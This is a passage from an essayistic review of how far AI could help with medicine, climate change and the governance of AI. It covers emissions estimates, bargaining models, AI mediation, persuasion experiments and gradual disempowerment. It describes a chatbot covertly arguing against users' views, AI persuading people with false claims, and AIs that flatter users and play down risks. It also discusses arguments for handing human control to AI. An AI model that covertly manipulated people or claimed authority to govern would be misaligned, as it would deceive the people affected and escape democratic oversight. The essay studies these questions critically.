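The most advanced example is probably rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. AI identified the protein to target and helped to design the molecule. *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* (Buntz, 2025) describes a trial of 71 patients. Those on the highest reported dose could forcefully breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air after 12 weeks. Rentosertib's developers wrote in *AI Meets IPF* that no drug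 discovered by AI had yet made it through clinical testing. Insilico Medicine (2026), the company that makes rentosertib, announced the start of a phase 3 trial in July.

Simon Cruwys, a pharmacologist who was not involved, told Drug Discovery News that he was unsure the drug would succeed in a larger trial. Insilico had used novel AI, but it had also relied on the industry's usual data and laboratory models for this disease, which he said had produced no new treatment in 14 years. In Amodei's terms, Cruwys thinks better data may be what is missing. If he is right, searching the same data more intelligently will mostly speed up the production of drugs that fail for the same reasons as before.

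### How much carbon AI could save

Climate change is a harder test for the optimist because of the fourth limit, constraints from humans. Researchers have still tried to estimate how much AI could reduce emissions.

The International Energy Agency's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing applications of AI, carbon dioxide emissions could fall by 1,400 million tonnes in 2035. That is about 4% of the 35,000 million tonnes that came from burning fuel in 2024. One such application is better control of heating and cooling, which can save about 10% of the energy a building uses.

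Data centres currently account for about 180 million tonnes of emissions a year, including those from computing unrelated to AI. The IEA calculates that the possible savings from AI in 2035 would be three to four times the emissions from data centres, which implies that data centres will then emit roughly 350 to 470 million tonnes. But it also found "no momentum" that would ensure wide adoption, so the savings could be marginal. People might also cancel out the savings, for example by switching from trains to self-driving cars.

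Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, reach a higher figure by examining three sectors that produce almost half of global emissions:

| Sector | How AI would help | Annual saving by 2035, in billion tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Getting more power out of wind and solar | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | Making substitutes tastier and cheaper | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | More shared journeys, cheaper batteries, better-placed chargers | 0.5 to 0.6 |
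| Total | | 3.2 to 5.4 |

They compare this with 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes caused by data centres and AI. Even with the lowest estimate of savings and the highest estimate of emissions, AI saves 1.6 billion tonnes more than it causes.

They rate each clean technology on how affordable, attractive and accessible it is. They then convert the ratings into a market share, using the S-shaped curve by which new technologies typically spread, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. AI raises some of the ratings and so moves the technology along its curve. The result therefore depends heavily on how large an increase they assume. In the most ambitious case, AI makes substitutes as cheap as every kind of meat and dairy product, and the substitutes' market share in 2035 rises from between 8% and 14% to between 27% and 50%. That assumption accounts for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes.

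The two estimates differ partly because they count different things. The IEA leaves out any breakthroughs that AI might make, while Stern and colleagues include new proteins and batteries. Stern and colleagues leave out any increase in consumption that greater efficiency might cause, and any help that AI might give policymakers. Their baseline starts from governments' announced climate pledges. If governments do not keep those pledges, emissions could be far above the totals in the paper, even if AI delivers all the reductions that Stern and colleagues predict.

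More recent figures suggest that the emissions are arriving faster than the savings. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' electricity demand grew by 17% that year and will double by 2030. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports, from the same 2026 study, that the IEA now expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035. The IEA also surveyed energy companies and found that poor data, weak policy and a shortage of digital skills were holding back their use of AI. More capable AI might make up for the lack of skills, but companies and governments still have to share the data and change the policies.

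The emissions that AI might add or prevent do not look very large compared with total emissions. IEA analysts writing in RiEnergia describe both concerns that AI could supercharge climate change and expectations that AI alone will solve it as overstated.

### Cheap technology and reluctant governments

AI might help with the climate by inventing clean technology that is cheaper than the alternatives, or by getting governments to do what they have so far avoided. People who say AI will "solve" climate change often don't specify which they mean.

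Amodei expects AI to help with climate change mostly by making technology cheaper. He accepts that "human societal factors" also hold back progress, but expects action to become so much less costly that many objections will disappear. Elsewhere in the essay, he observes that people tend to adopt technologies they can choose for themselves, whereas those that stall, like nuclear power, usually need a collective decision. Cheap electric cars are of the first kind, because people can buy them without a treaty.

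Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs *c* and prevents worldwide damage worth *D*, and that the country paying for the cut would have suffered a share *s* of that damage. The world gains from the cut if *c* < *D*, but the country gains from acting alone only if *c* < *sD*. If *D* is $100 and *s* is 5%, to use invented figures, the country has a selfish reason to act alone only when the cut costs less than $5. When it costs between $5 and $100, the country has a selfish reason to act only under an agreement in which others also make cuts.

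If AI lowers the cost from $60 to $3, no agreement is needed, but if it lowers the cost only to $20, an agreement is still necessary, though cheaper. For some technologies, the cost can even fall below zero, because the clean product is better value than the dirty one. But removing carbon dioxide from the air yields a product that hardly anyone wants for its own sake, so somebody has to pay for the removal even if AI makes it very cheap.

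The remaining problem is partly technical. The IEA estimated in 2021 that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 would come from technologies that were still prototypes or demonstrations. By 2023 it had lowered the share to about 35%, which still leaves plenty of technology for AI to help develop. But Stern and colleagues expect AI to do little for the adoption of solar panels and wind turbines, because these are already affordable and attractive. Where obstacles to adoption remain, lowering prices further may not be the most useful step.

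### Schmidt's bet

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the best-known case for relying on AI to solve the climate problem. At an event in 2024, someone asked him whether AI's energy needs could be met without abandoning conservation goals. According to Business Insider, he said that people would miss the climate goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it", and added, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

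In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Gary Marcus objected that Schmidt has a large financial stake in AI and that its promised benefits were speculative. He also thought Schmidt was confusing two kinds of AI: the chatbots that used most of the energy but could not reason reliably, and the specialised systems that might help with the climate but received much less money. His argument about the two kinds of AI is much weaker now that general-purpose models diagnose patients and prove famous theorems. Marcus also objected to a few rich people making such a bet for everyone, and that objection does not depend on how capable AI is.

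Elsayed-Ali (2025) argues that even if a very advanced AI produced practical nuclear fusion or much better solar cells, switching to clean energy would still be economically and politically difficult. Many of the necessary technologies already exist, and conflicting interests slow their spread. Elsayed-Ali makes the same criticism of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had listed "fixing the climate" among AI's future triumphs.

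Schmidt is open to this reply because he blames the failure on a lack of organisation and then bets on a technology. The bet makes sense if AI can make energy so cheap that people no longer need to be organised, or if it can somehow organise them. He did not say which he had in mind. He also did not have to choose between using AI and constraining it, since governments could tax data centres' emissions, as Elsayed-Ali recommends, and still use AI to design better batteries.

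The bet may add only modestly to emissions directly. On the IEA's figures, data centres in 2035 would emit about 1% as much as all fuel burning did in 2024. The greater danger is that governments do less in the meantime because they expect AI to solve the problem. Companies may also have only weak commercial reasons to use AI for the climate unless governments intervene, according to a press release from Systemiq, the firm where most of Stern's co-authors work.

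### From the politics of climate to the politics of AI

Someone who expects AI to overcome the politics of climate change believes it can help rival states make sacrifices now for a shared benefit later. An agreement to slow down or regulate AI requires much the same thing. The earlier calculation applies with little change if *c* is what a company or country loses by being careful and *D* is the expected harm that its care prevents. Each developer bears only a share of that harm, so it may take risks that are bad for the world as a whole. An author who expects AI to solve the first problem but not to help with the second should therefore explain why.

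There are reasons to expect AI to help less with the politics of AI than with the politics of climate. Governments have set climate targets for 2050 and later, but they may have only a few years to agree on rules for AI. Falling behind in AI also looks more dangerous, because a country with much better AI might gain the power to dominate its neighbours, which it would not gain by burning more coal than they do. Governments may also trust an AI's advice less when it is about AI, particularly if the company that built it would profit from weak rules. None of these reasons shows that AI would be useless, and an author who relies on the shortage of time would also have to explain why AI could not speed up the negotiations.

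An author who expects only cheaper clean technology from AI does not need to give the same reason, because that does not require AI to change a government's mind. A country can buy better batteries without trusting its rivals any more than before, and those batteries do nothing to limit what the rivals build in their data centres.

Such an author still faces the narrower question of whether AI could make safety cheaper, as it might make batteries cheaper. If aligning a system cost almost nothing, most developers would do it without a treaty, just as most drivers would buy an electric car that was better and cheaper. That would remove much of the political problem, but not the problem of people who want a well-aligned AI for bad purposes.

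Amodei bases his hopes for the climate mainly on technology, and he is consistent in recognising the limits of such hopes. In the same essay, he writes that he sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy and peace in the way he expects it to favour health.

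## Governing AI with help from AI

Amodei expects AI to do less for democracy and peace than for health, for a reason unrelated to misalignment. Two rival states could go to war even if each owned a perfectly loyal AI.

### An opponent with the same tools

In the 2024 essay, Amodei describes human conflict as adversarial, so AI can help both the "good guys" and the "bad guys". He thinks AI may even favour the wrong side, because it seems likely to improve propaganda and surveillance, which are major tools of autocrats.

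A tenfold improvement in medicine helps patients no matter who else has it, but in a contest, a gain in strength changes the odds only if it is unequal. Suppose, as a simple model, that each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined strength. If their strengths are 60 and 40, the stronger side wins 60% of the time. If AI makes both sides ten times as strong, their strengths become 600 and 400, and the stronger side's chance is still 60%. If only the weaker side gets the AI, its chance rises from 40% to 400/460, or 87%.

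So Amodei looks for ways to make it unequal. He describes conditions under which AI might favour democracy after all:

1. A coalition of democracies gains a clear lead in powerful AI, perhaps only for a while, by scaling quickly and restricting its adversaries' access to chips.
2. The coalition uses AI to achieve military superiority, and offers to share the benefits of AI with countries that support it.
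3. Its adversaries become so isolated that they prefer accepting the offer to competing.
4. Democracies use their better AI to counter propaganda and to give people in autocracies information that their governments cannot block.
5. People who are healthier, better educated and better informed turn against authoritarian rule. Dissidents get an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped to bring down the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević.

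AI directly improves politics only in the last two steps, and people have to achieve the first three first. Amodei says this would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" by democratic governments. His hope for democracy is conditional, like his hope for cures, but the condition is political and he doesn't expect AI to meet it by itself. He says he is much less confident about politics than about biology.

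The strategy could also make agreement harder. A state that expects a rival coalition to gain military superiority has a strong reason to race or steal the technology. Scaling quickly also seems at odds with Amodei's 2026 call for a slower pace, though he might answer that a coalition with a secure lead can afford to slow down. And a government with overwhelming military power might not stay democratic. In his 2026 essay on risks, Amodei calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

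### Bargains, forecasts and inspections

War harms both sides, and so does a reckless race to build AI, so an AI that helped rivals avoid either would benefit both. The contest model leaves out such shared benefits because it treats one side's gain as the other's loss.

Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 to each, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. Each will accept a peaceful division that gives it at least what it expects from fighting, which is its chance of winning times 100, minus 20. If one state puts its chance at 90% and the other puts its own at 60%, they demand at least 70 and 40, which add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. At least one state must be too optimistic, because the two chances cannot add up to 150%. If a forecaster both trusted lowered their estimates to 70% and 40%, they would demand only 50 and 20, leaving 30 to bargain over.

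In general, if the states put their own chances at *a* and *b*, the territory is worth *V* and war costs each side *c*, a deal is possible when

(*a* + *b* − 1) × *V* ≤ 2*c*.

Better forecasts help by making the left side smaller. Two AI companies that are each sure of winning a race are in much the same position. But each rival gains by exaggerating its strength and has little reason to believe a forecast from an AI the other built.

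AI might also help to verify agreements. If a state gains *G* by cheating and loses *L* if the others catch it, it has a selfish reason to comply only when the chance of detection is above *G*/*L*. If the penalty is four times the gain, the chance must be above 25%. An AI that compared satellite images, electricity use and chip sales might raise the chance from 10% to 50%. Another AI might help the cheating state to hide a data centre, which would bring back the adversarial problem. But here the parties can make detection easier in advance by writing inspections into the agreement.

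Neither forecasting nor inspection guarantees that a deal will last. A state that signs while weak may break the deal once it is strong, and the others may then be unable to punish it. This danger is especially serious for AI agreements if a small lead can grow quickly.

### An AI mediator

Researchers have tested whether AI can help ordinary people agree. In the best-known experiment, published in 2024, Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group wrote their opinions on a political question. One language model drafted statements for the whole group, and another predicted how strongly each member would endorse them. The members criticised the resulting statement, and the system revised it.

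*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports 5,734 participants, all living in the UK. About 56% preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were also less divided afterwards, as *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports, and the findings held in a separate sample representative of the UK population. The system at first weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, but after the critiques it tended to give minorities too much weight.

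A preference of 56% is a modest win, and Tessler and colleagues saw more promise in the system's speed and scale than in any superhuman skill. The language models of that time were much weaker than today's. But governments negotiating limits on AI would be giving up money and power, while the participants gave up nothing by endorsing a statement.

In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) tested an AI assistant that suggested messages to people having divisive political conversations online. When one person had the assistant, the other rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let opponents express their views, but neither changed position on the policy. Better conversations may still be useful without agreement, since people who disagree about a law often have to live under it together.

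Later work has mostly explored the limits of AI mediation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* describes a study of 1,850 people in Germany, who were less willing to take part in deliberation if AI helped to run it. People already sceptical of AI were the most reluctant. If they stay away, an AI mediator may find common ground only among people who trust AI. Participants answered questions about AI in the abstract, though, and might change their minds after using a good mediator.

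Deliberation also takes people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) observes that an AI can combine thousands of opinions, but participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would save time, but the people would not have heard the other side's arguments themselves, and might not accept a compromise their representatives had reached.

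### Better than champions at changing minds

The evidence that AI can persuade people is much stronger. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI systems competed with several kinds of human persuader. British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The table shows how far human persuaders shifted opinions compared with the control group, and how much further AI shifted them.

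| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost. In a separate test with real money, AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence out of a possible £1, while professional canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

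AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

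Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

These participants had agreed to discuss politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) instead tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to three groups. In one group, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation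 in which an AI openly tried to change their minds.

The eight weeks moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month. The single conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points on the same question.

Velez and colleagues emphasise how rarely the subject came up. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered it, and even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics, 40% never did. But this explains only part of the gap between the stealth treatment and the open conversation. If the stealth treatment affected only the 60% who encountered the subject, its effect on them was about 0.034/0.6, or 0.057, still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to have much less effect than a sustained argument.

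This is more reassuring about chatbots that secretly nudge the public than about a minister who asks an AI for advice on regulating AI, because the minister has raised the subject and wants a detailed answer. Someone auditing an AI system is in a similar position if the system can make arguments in its own favor.

### Persuading people and getting them to agree

Someone might fear that AI will talk people into anything, yet dismiss the idea that it could help them reach agreement. Both beliefs can be true, but holding them together needs an explanation, because a persuasive AI could also urge both sides to accept a compromise.

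The experiments allow a rough estimate of how much AI persuasion would help people agree. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, 48% of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% for groups of human persuaders. Suppose that two people both oppose a compromise, that AI talks to each separately, and that the same rates apply. Both would then support it 23% of the time (0.48²), compared with 6% to 12% for human persuaders. With ten opponents, AI would win over all of them less than once in a thousand attempts. So AI's skill at persuasion should make agreement between two parties much more likely, but it doesn't make unanimity likely in a large group. A mediator can do better by changing the compromise to suit the people involved, as the Habermas Machine tries to do.

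AI may do more to strengthen persuasion than to produce agreement, for several reasons. A persuader needs only one person's attention, whereas a mediator needs both sides to take part. If each side has its own AI persuader, the two may cancel out and leave the disagreement unchanged. Some disputes are about interests rather than opinions, and a company that would lose billions under a treaty may understand the arguments for it and still oppose it. If people agreed because an AI overwhelmed them with false claims, the agreement might collapse when they found out.

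These are good reasons to doubt that AI will settle every conflict, but they do not show that it will not help at all. Evidence about AI's harms and benefits also has to meet the same standard. Someone who fears AI persuasion because it works on paid volunteers cannot consistently dismiss AI mediation because only paid volunteers have tried it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Even if AI helps people to bargain, they can use that help only while their decisions still count. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that people could gradually lose their influence without any AI plotting to take it. They call this "gradual disempowerment". The argument runs roughly as follows:

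1. Companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper and better substitute in most of these roles, and also in making decisions and producing culture.
3. Competition penalises any organisation that keeps relying on people.
4. Organisations therefore depend less on people and have less reason to serve them.
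5. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. For example, people with less economic power have less influence over the laws that might protect it.

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online commentary, objects that aligned AIs would warn us. Only a few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the most powerful states. If those people have solved alignment, they can ask a truthful superintelligence whether they are about to lose control, and they have good reason to listen. They meet repeatedly, so each can reward the others for cooperating, and AI can help them coordinate. People would also still own companies and data centres even if nobody earned a wage. The commentary accepts that most citizens could lose power to a small elite, but guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power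 or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Defenders of the argument reply that a warning may not be enough. Suppose the owners of one company tell their AI to make the company as powerful as possible, and the owners of a competitor add the condition that they must stay in charge. If that condition limits the second company's AI at all, the first company has the advantage, even though both AIs did exactly what their owners asked. The second company's owners may know this and still be unable to stop it without an agreement. One reply is that the first company's owners might let AI make every decision and still collect the profits, but that works only as long as courts and governments enforce their property rights.

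It also matters whom a government's AI is aligned to. If it serves the state as an institution, ministers may be left approving decisions they did not make and cannot change, whereas if it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. The claim that aligned AI would warn us is therefore incomplete, because the AI might warn somebody who benefits from the danger.

The commentary also suggests a way its own objection could fail. People might prefer AIs that flatter them and play down long-term risks, and companies would then compete to supply such AIs. Developers would be able to build truthful AIs, and some would exist, but most people would ignore them because they would not want honest advice.

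*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises Kulveit and colleagues among others, points out that the argument from gradual disempowerment assumes uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose influence. That progress is not guaranteed, because mass unemployment or political unrest could disrupt the investment and supply chains that AI depends on, and frightened voters could restrict AI while they still had the power to do so.

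### What can wait for better AI

The commentary argues that work on gradual disempowerment can mostly wait because the process is slow, so people will understand it better once it begins and will have more powerful AI to help them respond. Waiting is sensible if people can still change course by then, but they may be unable to act on good advice once they have lost influence.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think AI could compress a century of technological progress into a few years and force people to make a rapid series of hard-to-reverse decisions on issues such as new weapons, AI-enabled autocracy, and how to treat digital minds. They accept that later AI could help with many of these problems, so people need not solve everything now. But some problems will arrive before the AI that could help, and some opportunities will close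 before then.

An agreement to share power is a good example of an opportunity that can be lost by waiting. Before anyone knows who will lead in AI, every country has some reason to accept a rule that protects the losers, because it might be one of them. Once one country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign. Even a brilliant AI negotiator developed after that point may have nothing to offer the leading country.

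By contrast, people can probably wait to write detailed tax rules for an economy in which AI does most of the work. Mistakes in those rules would do harm, but a later government could correct them. It is more urgent to decide who may control the first very powerful systems and how inspectors will get into the data centres, because those decisions affect who can correct mistakes later. Deciding who gets access to advanced AI is also urgent, because its owners may not choose to use it on the postponed problems.

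Anyone who says "AI will sort out governance later" should be able to explain what will keep the problem solvable until then. The same applies to anyone who says that AI cannot help and that people must settle everything today, because trying to write complete rules in advance could use up the time needed for the few decisions that cannot wait.

### Who has the right to decide

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that if an AI were honest, well aligned and better at governing than any government, refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake, since people are selfish and often incompetent. It compares human leaders in such a world to a ten-year-old making big decisions.

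The comparison assumes that governing requires only ability. A foreign power might run a country more competently than its elected government, but most people would deny that this gave it the right to take over. Authority usually has to come from the people subject to it. Doctors need consent too, but each patient can refuse a drug, whereas a law binds even those who voted against it. An AI can therefore find a cure without having authority over anyone, but however intelligent it is, it needs authority to govern.

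In November 2026, the heads of AI companies disputed this publicly. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on a debate over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), that report said some people inside Anthropic believed that sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Altman warned against a loss of "agency and control" (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, The Straits Times, 2026).

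Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. The Straits Times noted that he did not address his earlier remarks on the subject. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that he also accused his rivals of "vibes-based" positioning. All three men run or help to run companies competing for customers and public trust, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do with a very capable AI.

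Amodei's reply usefully distinguishes between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it carry out particular tasks by itself, about which he has mixed views. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026) gives his examples of such tasks as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software. He thinks more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. He can therefore expect AI to cure disease and still oppose letting it govern, without claiming that it would govern badly.

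The distinction is harder to apply inside government. In 2024, Amodei suggested that AI could help judges be more impartial, watch for violations of people's rights, and make sure that everyone receives the benefits they are entitled to. Each of these is a task, and a democratic government could legitimately delegate any of them to AI, as it delegates setting interest rates to a central bank. But together they cover much of what a state does. If officials have to approve thousands of AI recommendations each day without time to read them, AI may be governing in practice even though nobody decided that it should.

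People can also authorise an AI to govern them, at least within limits, by voting for it. For that authority to remain legitimate, they must be able to take it back. As well as a legal right to dismiss the AI, they will need honest information about how it is performing and someone who can do its work afterwards.
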